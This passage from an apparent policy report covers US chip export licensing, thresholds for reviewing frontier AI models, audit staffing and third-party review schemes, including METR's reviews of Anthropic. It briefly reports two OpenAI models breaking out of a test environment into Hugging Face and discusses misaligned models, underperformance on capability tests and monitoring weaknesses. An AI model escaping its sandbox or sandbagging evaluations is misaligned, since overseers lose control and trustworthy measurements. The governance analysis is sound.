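For the low-volume exception, BIS counted purchases from all sellers together and treated a parent company and its subsidiaries as one buyer. A seller could not know what its competitors had shipped, so it had to rely on the buyer's certificate. Thirty front companies that hid their common owner could have bought 51,000 chips in a year, more than a country's cap. Sellers had to send BIS each certificate within 30 days of shipping and notify it before any shipment of about 200 chips. BIS would have had the data to notice such a scheme if someone had analyzed it.

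The caps would also have limited the number of individual licenses. If every licensed order was larger than the low-volume limit, at most 29 orders would have fit under a country's three-year cap. Even if 20 countries had filled their caps, BIS would have approved fewer than 600 applications, or about 200 a year. Applicants had to attach a purchase order, which made it harder for a company to reserve part of a cap for chips it had not sold.

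Large data centers would mostly have relied on validated end user status. An operator with universal status needed approval only once. It could then build in any country outside the embargoed group, but could put no more than 25% of its computing power outside the allied countries and no more than 7% in any one non-allied country. American operators also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. In *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the White House expected the 7% share to amount to hundreds of thousands of chips.

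The vetting would have been demanding. Operators had to show that they had no ties to embargoed countries' militaries, report their chip inventories to BIS twice a year, and have an accredited outside assessor certify their security annually. Server rooms could not have windows, and each site needed either guards on patrol around the clock or an alarm system with a 15-minute response. National operators also had to list their customers and explain how they could prove that chips had not left the country, for example by timing signals to nearby servers. BIS could inspect sites and withdraw the status.

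### Why BIS did not enforce it

Nvidia called the rule a "200-plus page regulatory morass", according to TechTarget. Complexity is a serious fault in a system that relies on companies to classify their own sales. A small exporter would have had to work out a buyer's ultimate parent company, the buyer's purchases from other sellers and the processing performance of every chip, and could have broken the law through a misunderstanding.

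CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* argued that the caps would hurt countries whose AI ambitions depended on access to computing power, including India, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia. Malaysia was on track to have the world's third-largest data center industry by 2026. The rule partly addressed this objection by exempting chips bought by a national validated end user from the country's cap. But Malaysia would then have depended on operators that BIS could disqualify.

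On May 13, 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. In practice, it went back to deciding large foreign deals individually. Nazak Nikakhtar, who performed the duties of BIS's under secretary during Trump's first term, praised the confidential license terms for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as stricter than country caps. Confidential terms can be tailored to a particular buyer, but other companies cannot follow them without seeing them.

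The rule remained legally in effect for another 18 months. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded that the promise not to enforce it was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. The department had argued that it was only explaining how it would use its discretion. Pillsbury, a law firm, noted that companies had to judge for themselves the risk of ignoring a rule that was still legally in effect.

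An exporter using a general license decides whether an export qualifies without asking an official, so it needs the published rules to match what officials will enforce. BIS formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. It kept an exception that lets private companies outside China receive chips for manufacturing and storage.

### Changes to standing permission since 2025

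BIS also withdrew a standing permission that companies were already using. In September 2025, it announced that three facilities in China would lose validated end user status at the end of the year. BIS said it had closed a "loophole" that let chipmaking equipment reach Korean- and Taiwanese-owned factories in China without licenses. BIS now controls these factories' capacity and technology level.

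The new administration wanted more control over the factories. In its report, BIS does not accuse them of breaking their conditions. A company that builds a factory around a standing permission therefore faces a political risk as well as a compliance risk. The change also sent work back to licensing officers in a year when BIS was losing staff.

In November 2026, BIS exempted buyers with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States from its new license requirement for five countries, as long as the exporter files reports. The exemption is far simpler than the Diffusion Rule, which would have made the same companies prove their security and limit how much they built abroad.

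The location of a company's headquarters is easy to check but is weak evidence of how well the company guards its chips. The alleged Super Micro smuggling scheme, for example, involved a senior executive of an American company. BIS will also have to make sure that a front company has not set up a small American office and called it a headquarters. The reports could help if they name the data center and its operator, and if BIS has the staff to read them.

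### A general license for model releases

A similar permission could work for some AI models. Suppose Congress has already decided which models need approval, and CAISI has reviewed several of them in full. A developer could then release a similar model without a new review if it met the conditions below. The design is hypothetical, and the numbers are only examples.

| Condition | What the developer must do | What suspends the permission |
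|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Run published tests of hacking and biological skills with safeguards off, using a minimum amount of computing power | A score well above that of any model CAISI has reviewed |
| Safeguards | Pay outside testers to attack them for 1,000 hours, and fix serious weaknesses | A serious weakness still open after seven days |
| Security | Keep the weights on servers that meet a published standard, with a yearly outside certificate | Theft of the weights or a lapsed certificate |
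| Form of release | Offer access only through servers the developer controls | Publication of the weights |
| Incident reports | Report theft or serious misuse within 24 hours, and serious weaknesses within 72 | A late or missing report |
| Records | Keep test logs for five years and give auditors the model without safeguards | Refusing an auditor access |

A suspension would apply to one model, but a developer that filed a false certificate would lose the general license for all its models and have to apply for each one individually, perhaps for two years. With each review taking 30 days or more, the delays could cost a large company more than a fine would.

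Suppose a developer finishes an updated model and finds that it is only slightly better at hacking than a version CAISI has reviewed. The developer files its certificate and launches the same day. Three days later, another company's researchers find a way around the safeguards. The developer reports this within 72 hours and adds a filter by the end of the week, and its customers never lose access. Unlike Anthropic in the dispute over Fable 5, the developer would have known in advance what it had to fix and by when.

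The rules would still need an agreed definition of a "serious" weakness, and companies have only begun to draft one. The capability tests are a bigger problem, because a model's score depends on the tools and number of attempts it is given, so a developer that wants a low score can test halfheartedly. Requiring a minimum amount of computing power for the tests would help, but an auditor might have to repeat them to see whether the developer had tried.

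The most advanced models would often fail to qualify and still need individual reviews, because they would score higher than any model CAISI had seen. The general license would mostly help with updates, smaller versions and models from companies behind the leaders. These could make up most of a year's releases, so the license would let CAISI's reviewers focus on the few models that might bring new dangers.

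### Moving the work from approval to audit

To see how the workload would change, suppose that 40 of 50 models a year qualify for the general license and the other 10 get the six-person, 30-day review described earlier. CAISI gives 8 of the 40 an equally thorough audit after release, and two people spend three days checking each of the 40 certificates. It also investigates 25 incidents a year, each of which takes four people 20 days. Staff follow every model for six months. The numbers below are based on 70% utilization for everything except the six-month follow-up.

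| Work | Staff needed if every model needs approval | Staff needed with a general license |
|---|---|---|
| Full reviews before release | 35 | 7 |
| Certificate checks | 0 | 1 |
| Audits after release | 0 | 6 |
| Following models for six months | 25 | 25 |
| Investigating incidents | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 68 | 47 |

The general license would cut the staff needed before release from 35 to 8 but raise the staff needed afterward from 33 to 39. CAISI would still have to employ the people who build the tests. The staff totals understate the benefit to developers, because postponing an audit by a month would not delay a launch.

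Audits also have to be frequent enough to discourage cheating. Suppose a developer can save $20 million by skipping some tests. If CAISI audits eight of 40 models a year and each audit has a 50% chance of exposing a breach, the developer has a 10% chance of getting caught. The penalty would have to exceed $200 million for cheating to lose money on average. If staff shortages cut the audits to one a year, the chance of getting caught would fall to 1.25%, and the penalty would have to exceed $1.6 billion.

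BIS is better prepared for this kind of work than CAISI. Its enforcement arm grew from 171 funded positions in fiscal 2013 to 247 in fiscal 2024, according to GAO, and Congress has since funded more. But about 100,000 businesses keep export records, roughly 400 for each of the 2024 positions, and many enforcement employees investigate crimes instead of auditing records.

In an audit of firearms exports, GAO also warned that BIS risked inconsistent monitoring around the world because it had no dedicated personnel for end-use checks. In 2025, GAO recommended a long-term workforce plan. The Commerce Department agreed, but told GAO that December that it did not plan to respond further.

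An existing exemption for foreign employees shows the risk of relying too heavily on companies. Since October 2022, American companies have not needed a license to share certain advanced chip technology with Chinese nationals working in the United States. The agencies behind the exemption reasoned that companies had their own incentive to set up internal controls, but the inspector general later concluded that BIS could do more to reduce the risk of unauthorized releases. AI developers also have good reasons to protect their models, but a company racing a competitor may protect its weights carefully and still cut short its safety tests.

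CAISI would have to build an audit program almost from nothing. Developers now give CAISI access voluntarily, but an auditor would need a legal right to see a model's test logs and to use the model without safeguards.

Audits are also easier to neglect than applications, because exporters complain to Congress when BIS takes six months to issue a license but have little reason to complain about a missed audit. If Congress created a general license for AI models, it could require CAISI to publish how many audits it completed each year, how long they took and how often they found a breach.

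## Thresholds: deciding which models and sales need review

A general license exempts cases that meet a list of conditions, while a threshold exempts cases that fall below a set value on some measure, such as a chip's speed or the computation used to train a model. Where Congress or an agency sets the threshold largely determines how much work reviewers get.

Lowering a threshold catches more dangerous cases but also sends more harmless ones to review. Suppose developers release 50 models in a year and five of them are dangerous. A high threshold catches 20 models, including four of the dangerous ones, while a lower threshold catches 40, including all five. The regulator would have to do 20 more reviews to find one more dangerous model. By the earlier staffing estimate, that would take 14 more reviewers. If the regulator didn't hire them, its staff would have less time to review each dangerous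 model and might miss more of them than before.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advises lawmakers to plan for changing what a threshold measures as well as its value.

### Chip performance

US export rules measure an AI chip mainly by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bit length

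A multiply-accumulate operation, the basic step in running a neural network, multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The formula counts it as two operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number. Nvidia's H200 can do about 495 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,800. Its TPP is the same for 8-bit numbers, because it processes them twice as fast but they are half as long.

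The rules also use performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. Without it, a manufacturer could avoid the controls by selling several small chips instead of a large one. The H200's processor covers 814 square millimeters, so its density is about 19. The strictest category covers chips with either a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. The H200 meets both tests.

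The January 2026 rule set another threshold above these. A chip qualifies for case-by-case review for China only if its TPP is below 21,000 and it reads from memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 reads at 4,800. Nvidia's B200 exceeds both limits, with a TPP of about 36,000 and a memory speed of about 8,000.

These thresholds are easy to apply. An exporter can tell from a specification sheet whether a chip exceeds them, even before it has a customer, and a laboratory can check the result. But a manufacturer can design a chip to fall just below a published threshold. Nvidia's H20 had a TPP of about 2,370, when a lower tier of controls began at 2,400. Its memory was faster than that of the much more powerful H100, which made the H20 good at running trained models. The performance measures did not include memory speed, and BIS restricted the H20 separately in April 2025.

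The same rules have caught products with mostly harmless uses. In 2023 the 4,800 threshold caught Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card with a TPP of about 5,300. Nvidia then made a slightly slower version for China.

### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, according to Commission guidelines reproduced by PPC Land (2025). The Commission can also designate models below that threshold as posing systemic risk. Two US state laws on frontier AI safety, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26.

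For a typical language model, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers a model learns, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold and below the American one.

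Regulators can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the length of the training run. BIS approved sales of 75,000 chips to several Chinese companies. If 75,000 H200s ran at 40% of their peak speed, they could pass 10^26 operations in about 39 days.

Outsiders often lack the figures for either method. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates some models' compute from their benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch estimated Claude Opus 4's compute at 1.5 × 10^26 but thought the true figure was probably between 0.5 × 10^26 and 2 × 10^26, so outsiders could not tell whether the model was above California's threshold. In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, Ritchie (2026) urges companies to publish these figures, since they already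 know them.

Even a developer may be unsure which compute to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) ask in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* whether the total should include compute used to generate artificial training data or to repeat part of a failed run. A model that keeps learning after release might never have a final total. California's law counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but a developer close to the threshold will still have a reason to answer the other questions in its own favor.

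### A fixed line catches more models each year

xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above 10^26. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected how the number would grow.

| Date | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | 33, and possibly 22 more | A few |
| Start of 2026 | About 40 | 10 |
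| Start of 2027 | About 85 | 30 |
| Start of 2030 | Not estimated | 235 |

The figures of 40 and 85 are rough extrapolations from Epoch AI's projection that the compute of the largest training run would grow 4.6-fold a year, or tenfold in about 18 months. If the compute of other models grows at the same pace, the number of models above 10^26 in 18 months should match the number above 10^25 today. For mid-2025 this method gives 30, close to the 33 that Epoch AI counted.

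Epoch AI's projection is also uncertain, ranging from about 10 to 80 models for the 10^26 threshold at the start of 2027. It covers only notable models and counts all versions built from one training run as a single model.

On the median projection, about 20 models crossed the threshold of 10^26 FLOP in 2026, and nearly 120 will cross it in 2029. Reviewing every one would take 14 reviewers in 2026 and about 82 in 2029. Most of the additional work would be on models far behind the leaders, because by then the largest training run would use more than a thousand times as much compute as the threshold.

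A regulator could instead raise the threshold each year, for example by covering models trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run. Epoch AI's trend implies about seven such models in 2026 and 11 in 2030, so the caseload would grow slowly. But a model that can break into a bank's computer systems does not become safer when a competitor trains a larger one. The regulator would stop reviewing new models of that strength after about 18 months, even if banks had not improved their defenses.

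The European Commission can change its 10^25 threshold without new legislation, and the act requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art, according to the text on ai-act-law.eu. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code for the most advanced models assumed that it would cover only 5 to 15 companies. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they warned that the threshold might soon include models that are not among the most advanced.

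A regulator with the power to update a threshold may not use it in time. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*), and the Commission made a review of the threshold one of its priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*). But in April the Commission had still not committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

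### Capable models below the line

Training compute has also become a worse guide to what a model can do. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and a smaller version, o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although its training compute was almost certainly below 10^26 operations. Epoch AI thinks it was probably below 10^25.

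A developer can make a small model capable through distillation, which means training it on a larger model's answers. Distilling a frontier model into one with 30 billion parameters, using 20 trillion tokens, would take 3.6 × 10^24 operations by the formula above, about a third of the European limit. Yet the small model may have learned much of what made the large one dangerous. New York's legislature addressed this problem in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million.

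Reasoning models also do better when they can use more computation at run time, while working on a task. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity overall. An old model may therefore become more dangerous as run-time computation gets cheaper, without any new training that would bring it over a threshold.

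Compute has an advantage over other measures of a model because developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts. A regulator can therefore find out about a large model before it exists.

### The classified cyber benchmark

A capability threshold depends on what a model can do. The main example is the classified benchmark of hacking ability under the June 2026 executive order. After consulting the national cyber director, the White House science adviser and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides what score makes a model a "covered frontier model".

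NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) considers such a benchmark a sturdier basis for review than the training compute threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. That seems right for hacking, since the test would catch a small distilled model that a compute threshold would miss. But the benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not trigger review.

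A classified threshold is harder to game, because an AI developer can't design a model around it the way Nvidia could design the H20 around a published number. But it is also harder to follow, because a developer can't tell whether its model is covered without asking the government. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes.

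The executive order calls its framework voluntary, but Breaking Defense (2026) notes that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment and may not be told the result. It quotes Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group: "Being labeled a 'covered frontier model' isn't voluntary at all." But the NSA can hardly test a model before release unless the developer provides access.

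The main difficulty with any capability threshold is that someone has to test a model to find out whether it needs review, so the regulator cannot use the threshold to avoid testing. The NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

A quick first test would keep the work manageable. Suppose two people spend three days testing each of 50 models, and only the 10 that score above the threshold get the full six-person, 30-day review. The regulator would need about eight reviewers, compared with 35 if it fully reviewed all 50. But a short test with a small computing budget could underestimate a model's capabilities, and the model would then be released without further review.

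Developers may also have less reason to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brings them under regulation. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this incentive "perverse", because the public relies on developers for most of what it knows about these risks. They add that some dangerous properties may appear during training, when they are hardest to measure.

The government seems to be using its access more forcefully than the executive order suggests. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported on December 6 that the NSA scrutinizes unreleased models more than the public knows and sometimes slows them down. He wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", but he did not name the models or say which rules the administration applied. If this is accurate, a score on the classified benchmark can have nearly the same consequences as a license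 decision.

VandeHei also described how Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The government asked them to pause that work. Officials learned of this dangerous ability from the developers, and VandeHei does not say whether the benchmark would have detected it.

### Thresholds on the developer

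Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large AI developers instead of individual models. Their sample legal text covers companies that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plan to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American companies work at the frontier.

Some writers compare AI developers with banks rather than drug makers. A drug stays the same after it ships, so a regulator can approve it as a product. A bank's products can become risky overnight because of failures elsewhere in the bank, so regulators supervise the whole company. An AI developer can likewise make a model riskier by changing its safeguards, protecting its weights poorly or failing to vet an employee who sabotages the company's security. Approving the model would not cover these risks.

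Spending is also easier to follow than model design, and a company's budget changes more slowly than its products. A legislator who knows nothing about reinforcement learning can understand a $1 billion threshold. Small developers can be confident that they are not covered, and the regulator does not use its scarce expertise on them.

But a small developer can build something dangerous, and so can someone who modifies a large developer's published weights. In a controlled test, GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, produced working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, say the model developed the attacks from security patches that had not yet reached users. An American spending threshold would not cover a person running a copy of those weights, and enforcing it against a developer in China would be difficult.

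Whether a threshold measures revenue or spending also affects which developers it covers. California reserves its strictest duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A start-up that spent $2 billion on AI research in a year and sold nothing would avoid those duties, although it would exceed Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending threshold.

### The caseload each threshold would have produced in 2026

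The table estimates how many cases each threshold would have produced in 2026 and how many reviewers those cases would have needed, assuming each full review takes six people 30 days.

| Threshold | Cases in 2026 | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute above 10^25 | About 40 training runs | 28 |
| Training compute above 10^26 | About 20 training runs | 14 |
| At least a tenth of the largest run's compute | About 7 training runs | 5 |
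| Cyber benchmark, if 10 of 50 releases exceed it | 50 quick tests and 10 full reviews | 8 |
| Developer spending above $1 billion | 50 to 100 releases from 5 to 10 companies | 35 to 70 |

The government has not published how many models exceed the cyber benchmark, so the cyber row is only an illustration. The compute rows leave out updates and other versions built from the same training run, but the developer row includes them, at ten releases per company.

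A developer threshold limits the number of companies but not the number of cases, and if the regulator reviews every release, it produces the largest caseload of the thresholds compared here. It makes more sense if the regulator examines each company as a whole, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) recommends. If 12 people spent 60 days a year on each of ten companies, the regulator would need about 28 reviewers, however many models the companies released.

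A regulator can also combine thresholds. It could require every developer above a spending or compute threshold to report its models and run a standard set of tests, then fully review only the models with alarming scores. The first threshold would apply before training begins, and the second would keep the number of full reviews small. To cover small developers, the regulator would still need the power to review models below both thresholds.

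### Notification without approval

The EU and California already impose duties above a threshold without requiring approval before release. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | 10^26 operations, with the main duties on large developers |
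| Notice or publication | Notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the line or learning that a model will pass it | Publish a report when releasing a new model; large developers also publish a safety framework | Publish a safety framework |
| Serious incidents | Report without undue delay | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours |

European developers above the line must also test their models, reduce systemic risks and protect the models from theft. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate a model, restrict its access to the market, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies that the act may also cover models they never release.

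Notifications take little staff time to process, and they give the regulator a list of models and a developer to question about each. If two people spent three days reading each of 40 notices, the work would occupy about one reviewer, compared with 28 for full reviews. The regulator could then choose which models to investigate. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

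The regulator still depends on developers to report what matters. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the AI platform Hugging Face. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the act required a report of this incident but may not require one for similar future incidents.

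Whether a notice can prevent harm depends on when it arrives. A developer in California can publish its report on the day it releases a model, which is too late if the release includes the weights. The European notice can arrive months earlier, because a developer usually knows before training starts that a run will pass 10^25 FLOP. The AI Office could use those months to decide whether to test the model, but the developer does not have to wait for the results.

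## Review by accredited outside bodies

Governments sometimes have private bodies review the cases that meet the threshold for review. The government sets a standard and accredits bodies that it considers able to test against it. A developer takes its model to one of them and pays for the review, directly or through a fund that the whole industry supports. The body tests the model and reports what it found. Officials then decide whether to approve the release, or they leave the decision to the body and check a sample of its work.

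The amount of work this saves depends on how much the government delegates.

| What the outside body does | What officials still have to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests only | Interpret the results and decide | Laboratories that test AI chips before export to China |
| Tests and recommends a decision | Check the recommendation and decide | US reviews of lower-risk medical devices |
| Tests and decides | Supervise the body and investigate failures | European certification of medical devices |

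Delegating only the tests works for chips because a chip's speed takes little interpretation. Interpreting a model's test scores is the hardest part of the review, so a laboratory that reported only scores would save the government some computing power but leave that part to the government's few experts.

### Private reviewers of medical devices

A 1997 law lets accredited private organizations review some medical devices for the FDA. They handle 510(k) applications, in which a manufacturer argues that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The organization recommends a decision to the FDA, which then has 30 days to decide, not counting time spent waiting for more information. The figures below come from the FDA's *Third Party Review Organization Performance Report* (2026).

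| Fiscal year | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications accepted | 77 | 68 | 67 |
| Average time with the outside reviewer | 128 days | 121 days | 101 days |
| Average time with the FDA | 31 days | 29 days | 41 days |
| FDA decisions within 30 days | 87% | 84% | 71% |

Few manufacturers use the program. 510k Database's *Third-Party Review*, a page on an unofficial reference site, reports 60 third-party review applications in 2025. The site's records show an average of about 3,600 applications of all kinds a year since 1980, so the 2025 figure is less than 2% of an average year's total.

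Accreditation has not produced many active reviewers either. The FDA lists nine organizations, but two of them handled 204 of the 212 applications accepted over the three years.

The program may not save manufacturers much time. 510k Database says outside review is typically faster, but the FDA's figures don't include a comparison with similar devices the agency reviewed alone. In fiscal 2025, the whole process took 141 days on average, including the time manufacturers spent fixing their applications.

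The outside reviewers recommended clearance for all 205 applications that reached an outcome. This doesn't prove that they were lenient, because a manufacturer can correct or drop a weak application before the FDA sees it. The FDA cleared 175 of the devices and rejected nine as not equivalent, and manufacturers withdrew most of the rest. If the FDA had accepted every recommendation, it would have cleared those nine devices, about 5% of the ones it ruled on.

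Checking the recommendations takes up some of the time the program was supposed to save. Citeline's *Third-Party Review*, an undated trade press article, describes an FDA plan to eliminate the need for substantial re-review of almost all of these devices within three years. The published figures are in days, not staff hours, so outsiders can't tell whether the plan worked. But in fiscal 2025, half of the decisions still took the FDA 28 days or more.

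AI models would be harder to review this way than medical devices. A 510(k) reviewer can compare a device with an older one that doctors already use, but the AI models that most need review are those that can do something no earlier model could.

### Boeing employees who certified the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some manufacturers' own employees check aircraft designs on its behalf. About 1,500 people at Boeing had this authority, and an FAA office of just over 40 people supervised them. For the 737 MAX, the FAA at first delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing. It eventually delegated 79 of 91, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

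The aircraft's new MCAS software could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. During development, Boeing made MCAS more powerful and let it act on a single sensor's reading. An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to judge independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate. MCAS contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

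Boeing's reviewers also worked for the company whose product they were checking. In a 2016 internal survey, which a House committee published after the crashes, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

Congress kept delegation but tightened it in December 2020. The FAA now has to approve the individual employees who act for it, for example.

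Most proposals for AI would use independent bodies, which should reduce the pressure from managers. But independence would not have stopped the FAA from delegating so much that it missed a critical change. An AI developer can also change a model late in development, or loosen its safeguards after the outside reviewer has finished, and officials who read only a summary might not notice.

### Europe's shortage of certifiers

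In the European Union, organizations called notified bodies, most of them private, decide whether medium- and high-risk medical devices comply with the law. National authorities designate these bodies, and manufacturers choose and pay the one that reviews their devices. The system lost a lot of trust after a French company, Poly Implant Prothèse, filled breast implants with industrial silicone while a German notified body was certifying its quality controls.

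A stricter law in 2017 required more clinical evidence for many devices and made every notified body requalify, which often took well over a year. When the law took effect in May 2021, only about 20 bodies had qualified to do the extra review work, compared with more than 50 under the old rules.

By October 2022, manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications under the new law, and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates, according to the European Commission. About 17,000 certificates issued under the old rules were due to expire in the first five months of 2024. In March 2023, the EU extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk, to prevent hospitals from losing access to devices.

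Delegation moved the queue from government offices to private ones and created a second queue, because officials had to vet the reviewers before they could assess any medical devices. The same could happen more often with AI, since a standard for testing frontier models might need a major revision every year, whereas the main European device laws before 2017 dated from the 1990s. If reviewers had to qualify again after each revision, fewer would be available just when developers needed new certificates.

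### Proposals for AI

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposed a system in which government would authorize and oversee several private bodies, and a developer could choose whether to join one. The body would check that the developer met a heightened standard of care. In return, the developer would get protection from tort lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing its models.

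The private bodies would supervise the whole company, including its internal use of models, and compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. Ball argues that a central regulator would adapt too slowly, and that nobody yet knows which approach to governing AI works best, so several should compete.

Under this plan, a developer that has not joined can still release its model, so a shortage of reviewers would not delay any model. The plan also could not stop such a developer from releasing a dangerous model. How many developers would join depends on how much they fear lawsuits. A company that expects courts to reject claims over its customers' crimes would gain little from legal protection.

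Other people would bear some of the cost. If a criminal used a certified developer's model to empty someone's bank account, the victim could sue the criminal, who might be abroad or have no money, but would lose a possible claim against the developer. The public could still benefit overall if certification prevented enough harm. Ball's proposal also includes safeguards against private bodies lowering their standards to attract clients, but someone in government would have to notice when that happened.

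California's Senate Bill 813 would have put a similar idea into law. The original 2025 version would have had the state attorney general designate private bodies for three years at a time, and certification would have helped a developer defend itself against claims for injury or property damage. The bill stalled in a Senate committee that year. Fathom, an organization where Ball was a fellow, promotes the same approach and calls the private bodies independent verification organizations.

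Brundage and colleagues focus on how much confidence an audit should give. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What the auditor can establish | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly the properties of one system, relying heavily on the company's information | A starting point for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more confidential information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
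| AAL-3 | A fuller picture that takes fewer of the company's claims for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company is not deceiving the auditor in any important way | Not yet feasible |

The gap between AAL-2 and AAL-4 matters a lot for licensing, because an audit at the levels available now can catch carelessness and overconfidence but might miss something a developer is determined to hide. A license based on such an audit would still depend partly on the developer's honesty, as a chip license depends on the exporter's.

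Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, for example after a major change to a model. To keep auditors honest, they propose an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, similar to the US board that oversees accounting firms. Several of the paper's contributors work for organizations that evaluate AI models and could benefit from such a system, though they also know its practical problems better than most people.

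### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published several reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments in 2026. These reviews are the best evidence so far of what an outside reviewer can do, though METR had no government accreditation and no power to stop a release.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of a report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research. METR said publicly that it did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion.

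In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR assessed Anthropic's later claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developer did not intend) was low as of July. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

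A licensing official would find that distinction useful. If a model is safe only because its abilities are limited, its approval should not carry over to a more capable successor, even one with the same safeguards.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review. It redacted nothing, and they made only minor changes after its comments. The internal version still changed their view, because it included examples, missing from the public version, that made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than outsiders would have thought.

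METR has since had much better access. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting "employee-like access". *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the team's six members can use Anthropic's internal tools almost as freely as the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis.

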